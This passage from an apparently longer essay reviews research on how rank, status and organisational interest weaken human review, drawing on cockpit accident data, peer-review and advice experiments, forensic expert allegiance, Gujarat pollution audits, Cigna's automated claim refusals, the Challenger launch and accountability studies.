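A captain has both power and status. Hays, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale of Two Hierarchies*, define power as control over resources that other people value, and status as the respect others give someone. A person can have one but little of the other, like a manager who decides bonuses but gets little respect, or a retired surgeon whom everyone consults.

The difference between power and status matters because power can make it risky to contradict a boss who is wrong, while status can stop people from realising that the boss is wrong. Protecting staff from retaliation may help those who see the mistake to speak up, but it does nothing for those who believe the boss. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that people with high status tend to consider others' perspectives more, while people with high power tend to consider them less.

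### Thirty-seven accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 for which investigators had held the crew at least partly responsible. The researchers identified 302 errors in the investigation files, 70 of which were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 of the 70 cases, investigators had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

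These figures don't show that first officers rarely challenge captains, because the sample leaves out flights on which a challenge prevented an accident. If first officers challenged 95% of dangerous mistakes and every challenge worked, all the accidents caused by such mistakes would still come from the other 5%. The files also didn't show whether a first officer missed a mistake or saw it and said nothing.

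Bad tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable landing, made up 22% of the crews' original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. Procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist, made up 31% of the original errors but only 16% of the unchallenged ones. The NTSB suggests that a first officer can point out a forgotten switch without questioning the captain's authority, but that challenging a decision is more awkward. Rank may not be the whole explanation, though, because 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors were failures to act, which gave the first officer no obvious moment to speak.

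It is also common for captains to continue a bad approach. According to The Conversation, a 2011 study found that pilots continued with the landing in 95% of the unstable approaches where they should have gone around. Most of these flights evidently ended safely, and going around has its own risks.

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents (81%), although captains and first officers usually take turns, so captains fly only about half of all flights. But captains often take the controls in bad weather and normally steer on the ground, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which circumstances like these might have put the captain in control. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If the two pilots were equally likely to be flying, the captain would have been flying in 13 or more of those 15 only about once in 270 times.

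The NTSB, however, drew no conclusion from this. When the captain flies, a junior colleague checks the captain's work, but the captain also has less attention to spare for decisions. In a NASA simulator study, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the plane themselves.

*Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a review of 18 studies by Stuart Beveridge and colleagues, which concluded that crews tend to perform worse when the captain flies. The reviewers attribute this to workload and first officers' inexperience as well as rank. In one of the studies, captains and first officers who were flying were equally unlikely to challenge the other pilot's mistakes, a result that workload explains better than rank does.

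Many of the crews also barely knew each other. Of the 15 accidents with records, 11 happened on the pilots' first day together. The NTSB estimated that first days together make up only 7% of crews' days at one airline and 30% at another.

Tarnow argues that up to 20% of airplane accidents might be preventable if first officers monitored and challenged captains as well as possible. A count of past accidents can't confirm this estimate, because the estimate also depends on how captains would have responded to the extra challenges.

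### What first officers say and do

Surveys can include pilots whose flights ended safely. In a survey of 249 British airline pilots, nearly 40% of first officers said they had failed to tell a captain about a safety concern more than once. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience and authority.

The survey is old. The Flight Safety Foundation dates the report to 1992 but cites a conference paper from 1983. The 40% is a share of first officers, not of safety concerns, so a first officer who spoke up 98 times and kept quiet twice would count the same as one who never spoke up.

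In *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* (2022), Fabre and colleagues tested a captain's influence directly. They asked 17 student pilots to decide, alone, whether to land or go around in 50 scenarios at four levels of risk. Then a uniformed Air France captain who flew the A380, the largest passenger airliner, came in and shook each student's hand. He told an invented story about landing successfully in difficult conditions, and left.

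The students then acted as the captain's first officers. They made one private decision before learning his choice and a final one afterwards. The captain followed a script in which he landed in all but the extremely risky scenarios.

In the moderately risky scenarios, students chose to land 57% of the time when alone. That likelihood rose by 19% when they worked with the captain, even before they knew his decision, so they couldn't have been copying him. The researchers suggest that they wanted to look competent. In the highly risky scenarios, students chose to land 34% of the time when alone. That likelihood rose by 15% with the captain, but only after they learned that he would land.

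Students who saw the captain as more authoritative moved further towards his choice. How trustworthy they found him made no detectable difference, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 17.

The captain's influence helped in the extremely risky scenarios, where he chose to go around. Students landed 30% of the time when alone, but insisted on landing only 8% of the time once they knew his decision. Deference moved students towards the captain's choice, whether it was reckless or careful.

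The researchers made the gap in rank as large as they could, so the effect is probably smaller in an ordinary cockpit. Every student did the scenarios alone first, so practice may account for some of the change.

### The same work under a different name

A captain's opinion may carry more weight even when nobody fears him. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (1998), Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues gave student aviators biographies of two colleagues, identical except that one was called a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on every quality, including intelligence and teaching ability.

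Psychologists call this status generalisation, the habit of treating rank in one area as a sign of ability in others. It is reasonable to guess that a captain flies better, because captains usually have more experience, but it is harder to justify inferring that someone is more intelligent from a job title when everything else on the page is the same. The students rated strangers on paper, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is among working crews.

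Status generalisation can also make senior people take a junior's warning less seriously. Before an Air Florida plane crashed in Washington in 1982, the first officer gave several hesitant warnings, including "that don't seem right, does it?", but the captain didn't act on them.

Academic publishing allows a stricter test because researchers can send out the same work under different names. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. The cleanest comparison comes from 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author and then each received a manuscript showing Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

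| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher for new information and for whether the data supported its conclusions, although the text was the same.

An author's Nobel prize may be reasonable evidence that a paper is sound, especially for the parts a reviewer can't check. But an editor who knows the author's name already has that evidence. If a reviewer's recommendation also reflects the author's reputation, the editor may count it twice, believing that two independent sources agree.

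Nobody knows the right verdict on the paper, so the experiment can't show which group judged it best. The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors, and reviewers may have inferred things besides fame from the names. The disadvantage of being unknown also shrank when the invitation itself named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted that invitation were more lenient, and their recommendations weren't significantly harsher than those of reviewers who saw no name.

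Observational evidence is consistent with this. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 papers at 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see authors' names. The researchers adjusted for the conferences' size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

### Power and advice

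Experiments on advice usually ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's and let them revise their own. Researchers then calculate how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a university charges $30,000 a year, hears $40,000 from an adviser and settles on $32,000, the weight on the advice is 0.2, because they moved a fifth of the way towards it. Averaging the two estimates would give a weight of 0.5, and is often a good policy when neither person is known to be more accurate.

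See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, ran four studies of whether power makes people take less advice:

- In a survey, 208 people about to start a business degree rated their own power at work, and colleagues rated how open they were to advice. Those who reported more power took slightly less advice, but only after the researchers adjusted for gender, time spent working together and whether colleagues considered the person a good leader. The unadjusted correlation was −0.09 and not statistically significant.
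- In a laboratory, 63 students estimated university fees. Those who generally felt more powerful gave less weight to advice, with a correlation of −0.33.
- In an online experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of coins in jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it and others about recent meals. The average weight on advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 in the group that wrote about meals.
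- In the last experiment, 126 students wrote about having or lacking power and estimated fees again, this time with advice from real students, which was often wrong. The weight on advice was 0.19 in the high-power group and 0.25 in the low-power group.

The high-power groups in both experiments were also more confident in their first estimates, although these were no more accurate. See and colleagues conclude that confidence explains at least part of the effect. A powerful person who ignores advice may therefore sincerely believe they don't need it.

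The evidence that power makes final answers worse is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only the last experiment could test this, because the second and third studies gave everyone correct advice. In the last experiment, high-power students' final estimates were wrong by $10,015 on average and low-power students' by $8,748, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). A second comparison, with the error students would have had if they had always averaged their first estimate with the advice, was significant. Low-power students' error was within about $500 of that benchmark, and high-power students' was about $1,500 above it.

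Everyone took too little advice by that standard, including people who had just written about being powerless, and power made the problem worse. But a few minutes of writing is very different from a career as a captain or a senior judge, and the advisers in these experiments were anonymous peers, not subordinates.

### When rank helps

Hierarchy also has uses, because someone has to settle disagreements, and in an emergency it helps if everyone knows who. The fatal collision at Detroit in December 1990, one of the accidents in the NTSB study, happened after a plane taxied onto an active runway in poor visibility. Investigators partly blamed "a virtual reversal of roles" between the plane's captain and first officer. The Conversation describes a Southwest Airlines accident in which the captain gave in to indirect pressure from the first officer to continue a dangerous landing.

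Hays and colleagues tested when differences in power help teams. They put 315 American students into 63 teams of five for a military simulation in which members had to pool information to find targets. In some teams, a commander could approve or change everyone's decisions, while in others nobody could overrule anyone. The researchers also varied status by telling some teams that certain roles were more important and deserved more respect, and giving the people in the top roles gold stars and better pens. They told the other teams that everyone deserved equal respect.

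When team members had unequal status, giving some of them power over others made people withhold more information, they said. The researchers estimate that this lowered a team's score by about 13 points. When all members were equally respected, power differences made people withhold less and raised the score by about 7 points. The average score was 32.

These estimates cover only the effect that passed through withheld information, not everything a commander might change. The benefit also didn't appear in the researchers' field study of 50 project teams in China, where power differences were associated with more withholding in teams with large status differences and had no detectable effect in the others.

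The combination that worked best in the laboratory may be hard to maintain. Chinese teams with larger differences in power also tended to have larger differences in status. Even in the experiment, adding a commander made members' status less equal. A captain can keep the final say without everyone assuming the captain's opinion is best, but the team may have to work at it.

A respected ally can also help people resist pressure. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they check. In *Does Status Equal Substance?*, Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2022) asked 170 experienced auditors in the Netherlands to review a client's valuation of its property. The client had used a low discount rate, which made the property look more valuable. Each auditor also got a report from a valuation specialist.

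The researchers gave some specialists marks of status, such as a seat on a charity's board and a habit of speaking first. Other auditors had said these marks reveal little about competence, but the auditors in the study still rated the specialists who had them as more competent. When a specialist disagreed with the client and gave good reasons, auditors moved further from the client's figure if the specialist had high status.

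This effect seems to have come from the specialist's perceived influence. Auditors' ratings of that influence predicted how far they changed their judgements, but their ratings of the specialist's competence didn't. High status didn't persuade auditors to accept a weakly argued report that supported the client. In a follow-up experiment, auditors found a high-status specialist less credible than an ordinary one when the work was poor. Professionals can therefore avoid being swayed by status when they can examine the work and its faults are visible.

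### What crew training has changed

Airlines have tried to reduce these problems through crew resource management, training that teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them. It covers briefings, communication, dividing tasks, and how to challenge a colleague and respond to a challenge.

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the intended direction, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it had made flying safer. Serious accidents are so rare that an airline would need a very large number of flights to detect a difference. The American passenger death rate fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, while some airlines were introducing the training, but many other things about flying changed too.

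Accident reports can't show that the training has failed, either. After a captain rejected a first officer's request to go around and crashed in Houston in 1996, the American aviation regulator told airlines not to punish pilots for asking appropriate questions. The NTSB complained 13 years later that it was still investigating similar accidents, but it would have had some to investigate even if better training had prevented most of them.

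The content of the training may matter a good deal. The first officer at Lubbock had taken a course in crew resource management, but it included no role-play for practising assertiveness. The NTSB recommended adding such exercises for first officers, and teaching captains to lead in a way that encourages them to speak up.

Milanovich and colleagues explain why captains need training too. A captain who thinks that first officers know less may see a more forceful one as insubordinate, and in one case they cite, assertiveness increased hostility. They also point out that a first officer who defers to a captain will be assertive with someone more junior, which suggests that the problem is the relationship rather than a timid personality.

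### What a second person adds

Organisations often add a second person in the hope of catching the first one's mistakes. This works only if the second person notices a mistake, mentions it and gets the first to change course:

correction rate = P(notices) × P(speaks up, having noticed) × P(is heeded, having spoken)

Suppose a senior official gets 100 cases wrong, and a junior colleague working independently would spot 70 of the mistakes. If the junior trusts the senior so much that they spot only 35, mention half of those and persuade the senior half the time, they correct about nine. Teaching the junior to mention every mistake they spot raises this only to about 18, because the senior still dismisses half of them. If the senior also learns to accept every valid objection, the number rises to 35. The junior still misses the other 35 they would have spotted independently, because they trust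 the senior too much.

These numbers are invented, but they show why two signatures may be little better than one. Review is only nominal when a junior must approve a superior's decisions but can't refuse without the superior's consent.

The formula leaves out a benefit of deference. A junior who usually agrees will seldom talk the senior out of a correct decision. If the senior is nearly always right and the junior often isn't, deferring may be the better policy, but then there is little reason to require the junior's approval as a check.

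Organisations can try to improve each part of the formula. Juniors are more likely to notice a mistake if they record a judgement before hearing the senior's, for the same reason that a second fingerprint examiner should work without knowing the first one's answer. This may not be enough if they know whose decision they are checking, since Fabre's students took more risks even before they knew what the captain had chosen. Names can be hidden from reviewers at a journal but not in a cockpit, where the first officer always knows who the captain is.

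The best order may be different for the senior person. See and colleagues suggest that powerful people might take more advice if they heard it before forming their own view, though they didn't test this. A meeting can allow both orders if the juniors write down their views first and the boss speaks last.

A rule can also remove the need to persuade the senior person. According to The Conversation, if either pilot calls for a go-around, the crew is expected to carry it out, whatever the caller's rank. But the junior pilot still has to call for the go-around. The first officer at Lubbock asked the captain a question instead, which the captain answered.

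## Experiments and inquiries on organisational interest

A reviewer who is alert, has enough time and isn't afraid to speak may still lean towards the answer an employer wants. Some do so knowingly, but experiments have found the same bias in professionals who had a duty to be impartial and earned nothing extra for a favourable answer. An organisation that guards only against dishonesty will therefore miss some of this bias.

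### Wanting a particular answer

In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion they have a reason to want. Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that they still try to be rational. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and believe it only if they find enough support to persuade an impartial observer. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, or that with a different motive they could have justified the opposite answer.

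The threat of punishment may deter liars, who know the truth and say something else, but a motivated reasoner believes the answer and could honestly swear to it. Motivated reasoners are still more constrained than liars, because they can't believe something they can't justify. Kunda reports that people accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong.

One of her own experiments shows people applying uneven standards of proof. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no such difference. In a later study with B. R. Sherman, people with a reason to reject a piece of caffeine research rated its methods as less sound than other readers did. In signal detection terms,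 they wanted more evidence before accepting the research but could still tell the stronger parts of its method from the weaker ones.

A motive can also affect which rules people think of. Suppose a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run was green. If 15% of the city's cabs are green and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, the chance that the cab was green is only 41%. People usually ignore the 15% and answer about 80%. Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope found that people did take the share of green cabs into account when asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer. Wanting a low answer led them to a correct rule that others overlooked. Kunda points out that the experiment can't show whether they searched only for rules that helped their side or just thought harder.

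Many studies of motivated reasoning compare people who already held different beliefs, and those beliefs could explain the results without any motive. For example, a smoker who doubts a report that smoking is harmful may already have thought the habit fairly safe. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists distinguishing motivated reasoning from other sources of bias as an open problem. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning whom each person works for.

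### The same files for the prosecution and the defence

Courts ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a sexual offender is to reoffend. In real cases, experts hired by the prosecution tend to give higher risk scores than those hired by the defence. But this may be because lawyers choose experts who already favour their side. Experts also choose their cases, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* found that experts who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

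To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 experienced experts to score the same four offenders' files (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). The experts first attended a two-day workshop on the scoring. Weeks later, they met a real lawyer and started what they thought was consulting work, some for the prosecution and others for the defence.

Although nobody had offered them more money for a higher or lower score, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with differences of up to d = 0.85. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

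The experts used the PCL-R, which measures psychopathic traits and relies partly on the expert's impressions, and the Static-99R, which is mostly a count of recorded facts such as age and past convictions. The side an expert worked for had more effect on PCL-R scores. The difference between the two sides' Static-99R scores was significant for only one of the four offenders, according to a blog post, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Fixed scoring rules seem to limit how much an expert's motives can affect the score.

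The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether one side's scores shifted or both did. It also can't show whose scores were closer to the truth. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in this work try to be objective and that not every expert's scores were biased.

Later experiments suggest that allegiance may affect experts' choice of evidence more than their final verdict. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a study in which Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on child witnesses to review a police interview in an invented abuse case. Despite the article's title, the experts' planned testimony favoured the side that had hired them only when the interview was reasonably sound. When the officer had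 asked blatantly leading questions, experts on both sides planned to focus on the interview's flaws. Their ratings of the interview's quality and the child's accuracy didn't depend on who had hired them.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split among 159 German psychologists and psychology students. Those working for the defence rated a child's statement about as credible as those working for the other side, but emphasised more of the evidence against it. An expert's rating can therefore look impartial while the reasons for it are one-sided, and a judge who relies on those reasons may not know what the expert left out.

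Half of the participants also used a structured method, comparing every piece of evidence with every hypothesis in a table. This made no significant difference to the bias. The sample was smaller than the researchers had planned, so they could have missed a modest benefit. But they cite two earlier sets of experiments in which asking people to consider alternatives had little or no effect.

Telling experts to be careful may not help much either. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and believe that willpower and introspection can correct bias.

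### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who could lose a client by reporting bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, about half of which switched to a new system:

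- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Other engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

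Readings that cluster just under a legal limit look more like fabrication than motivated reasoning. The case for the reform holds either way, because removing the reason to want a particular answer should reduce both. Instructions to be honest would have affected only auditors who were willing to follow them.

The trial can't show which part of the package produced the effects, since most of the changes were introduced together. An organisation that copied the random assignment but left out the repeat measurements might get less benefit. The effect on pollution also depended on factories expecting the regulator to act on a bad report. Even so, few studies of reviewers trace the effects of incentives through the reports to the harm that the reports were meant to prevent.

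### Knowing your role, and admitting it

People can develop a bias towards a side within minutes of joining it. In experiments published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, and close guesses earned a bonus. The pair then tried to agree a settlement.

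When students learned their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same interest in the result, but the second group read the evidence before knowing which side they were on. An organisation could use this by having reviewers read the case before they learn which answer suits their employer, although a doctor working for an insurer always knows which answer the insurer would prefer.

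In another version, the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses of their own side's case before negotiating. Only 4% of the pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. This worked better than structured methods have with expert witnesses, perhaps because the students had to argue against themselves instead of weighing every hypothesis equally. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

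Disclosing a conflict of interest is a common remedy, but in some experiments it has made advice more biased. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person got advice from someone who had looked at the jar closely. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers paid when the other person guessed too high suggested $20.16 if the payment arrangement was secret, and $24.16 if they had to disclose it.

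People who received the advice discounted it after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than people who did not know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so after giving a warning, and because they wanted to counteract the discount they expected.

The result doesn't always hold. In 2013, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure neither helped nor hurt in a similar game. In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could turn down a conflicting interest, more of them did so if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better when advisers can avoid a conflict, because it gives them a reason to do so.

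### When delays cost more than mistakes

A reviewer's own incentives can have the same effect as a wish for a particular answer. Take the 1,000 proposed refusals from the first section, of which 130 are wrong, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.6 who can either sign each refusal or hold it for a closer look. A needless hold costs the reviewer one point on a scorecard, and signing a wrong refusal costs m points. If p is the probability that the refusal is wrong, holding it is better for the reviewer's score when:

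p × m > (1 − p) × 1, which means p > 1 ÷ (1 + m)

Suppose the company sets the penalty for signing a wrong refusal at 10 points. If it finds every mistake, the expected penalty, m, is 10 points. But if it learns of a mistake only when the patient appeals, and 5% of patients do, m is half a point.

| | Company finds every mistake | Company finds 5% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for signing a wrong refusal | 10 | 0.5 |
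| Probability of error that justifies a hold | 9% | 67% |
| Wrong refusals held, out of 130 | 111 | 27 |
| Right refusals held needlessly, out of 870 | 254 | 7 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, and the company can truthfully say that it treats mistakes as ten times worse than delays. The reviewer catches 84 fewer mistakes only because most mistakes are never discovered, while all delays are.

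A scorecard that measures speed is harsher still, because it penalises useful delays as much as needless ones. If reviewers lose a point for every hold, they get the best score by signing everything, including wrong refusals. Real reviewers don't calculate this, and many care about patients as well as scores, but they can learn from experience which kind of mistake leads to a conversation with their manager.

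### Cigna's doctors

Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years, said she kept finding mistakes in files prepared by the company's nurses, such as the wrong name or body part (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which almost certainly prevented a refusal. But Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each case, and Day said her managers told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna says it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently.

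The batch refusals in the first section came from a separate process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). According to ProPublica, one medical director refused about 121,000 claims this way in the first two months of 2022. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, that would have taken about 40 hours.

Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before refusing it can cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been less trouble to pay for cheap tests. PxDx removed most of the cost of review. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said it stopped payment for unneeded care and had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

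In July 2023, Cigna (2023) replied to what it called "media misrepresentations". It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that PxDx refusals are less than 1% of all its claims. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's, because less than 1% of a large insurer's claims can still be hundreds of thousands. Cigna also said that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code and that most patients owe nothing extra after a refusal.

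Cigna also denies that its doctors have any incentive to refuse claims, and says the savings go to employers and other clients, not to Cigna. Even if that is true, an insurer that keeps its clients' costs down will find it easier to keep those clients. The scorecards reported by ProPublica rewarded speed, not refusals, but when the software has already proposed a refusal, a doctor who wants to be quick has to agree with it.

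In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list doesn't mention the patient's medical records. A doctor who sees little more than the codes the software has already compared can add little, however long the review takes.

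The patients suing Cigna say it promised that doctors would make decisions but provided "superficial rubber-stamping". Their two remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and that it broke California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let these claims proceed given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor assess medical need.

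One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had not decided whether the other two plaintiffs could represent everyone affected. Under the timetable both sides proposed that month, they will still be filing arguments about this in March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

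The bulk approvals are well documented, but there is still dispute over how long the doctors spent, what they looked at and whether that satisfied the law. The number of wrong refusals is also unknown. A refusal can be correct under the written policy even if no doctor read the file, and ProPublica didn't re-examine a sample of claims, whereas the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

### The night before the *Challenger* launch

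On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned NASA that cold would make the rings less effective. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

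According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided to recommend a launch without the support of the engineers who had raised the concern. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so his boss signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' continuing objections.

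The approval process therefore included a person with the knowledge and courage to refuse, but his refusal didn't stop the launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position under pressure from NASA, a major customer it wanted to satisfy. It also criticised NASA's schedule, under which the agency planned to go from nine shuttle missions in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990.

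Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. NASA seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe, instead of asking Thiokol to show that it was safe. Kunda's theory predicts this change of threshold, although a single meeting can't show what caused it.

The engineers' evidence was also incomplete. They presented data mainly on flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The commission compared all the earlier flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The comparison needed no new data, but it was much easier to think of after the accident.

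The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen damage to the O-rings, analysed it, and accepted it as a tolerable risk when the shuttle came back safely, and each decision made the next one easier. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Boisjoly's group had taken part in it, so when they objected to launching in the cold, they were arguing against a position they had helped to establish.

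Vaughan accepts that the schedule mattered. In her account, years of pressure had shaped what everyone considered normal, so nobody had to weigh safety against the schedule that night. McDonald disagreed and continued to blame the managers and the pressure on them. A House of Representatives committee that reviewed the commission's work in 1986 put more weight on years of poor technical decisions than on the communication that night.

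The sequence of events is well established, but the managers' reasons are not, and the remedy depends on those reasons. If the managers gambled, NASA needed to change their incentives or punish them. Neither would have helped much if they sincerely believed that the risk was normal. In that case, NASA needed an outsider to question what the group had come to accept.

### Who takes the blame

Adding a person to a process can also protect the organisation when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest human may take the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

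In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board gave Vasquez's inattention as the main cause, but it also criticised Uber's handling of safety. The car's software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of people on board from two to one. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

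Vasquez failed at her job, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but punishing her did nothing to make the next safety driver more alert. Uber had assigned one person to watch for a rare failure hour after hour, which people are known to do badly.

Elish's argument rests on a few cases she chose to illustrate it, so it can't show how often this happens. A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues offers some experimental support. The researchers gave members of the public descriptions of crashes in which a human and a car shared control and both made a mistake. Participants blamed the human more than the car. That may sometimes be fair, but it gives companies a reason to keep a human nearby.

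The Cigna case shows that the protection has limits. Patients sued Cigna even though the doctors' names were on the letters. They are also using the signatures as part of their case, arguing that these gave a false impression of medical review.

### When having to explain helps

One way to address these problems is to make reviewers accountable. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it improves thinking only in certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how they reached the decision.

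Each condition rules out an easier way to satisfy the audience. People who know what the audience wants tend to say it. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend themselves. People judged only on the result may stick to a failing decision to avoid admitting it was wrong.

Having to justify a decision can improve it more if people know this before they see the evidence. Kunda describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. Those who learned this after reading the evidence, but before giving a verdict, did no better than people who weren't accountable. In a later study, people who expected to justify their impressions of strangers predicted the strangers' answers to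 a personality test more accurately, and were less overconfident.

Even well-designed accountability can make judgement worse. In 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountable people let irrelevant details dilute their judgement more than others did. Suppose someone is predicting the grades of a student who studies 31 hours a week and plays tennis. The tennis is irrelevant, but someone trying hard to consider everything may make a less confident prediction because of it. Accountability makes people think harder, which helps only if they know a good way to think about the problem.

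By these standards, the accountability described in the Cigna reporting was poorly designed. The doctors knew that the scorecard measured speed. The Gujarat auditors were in a better position, because they knew before taking a reading that someone who wanted only the true figure might repeat it.

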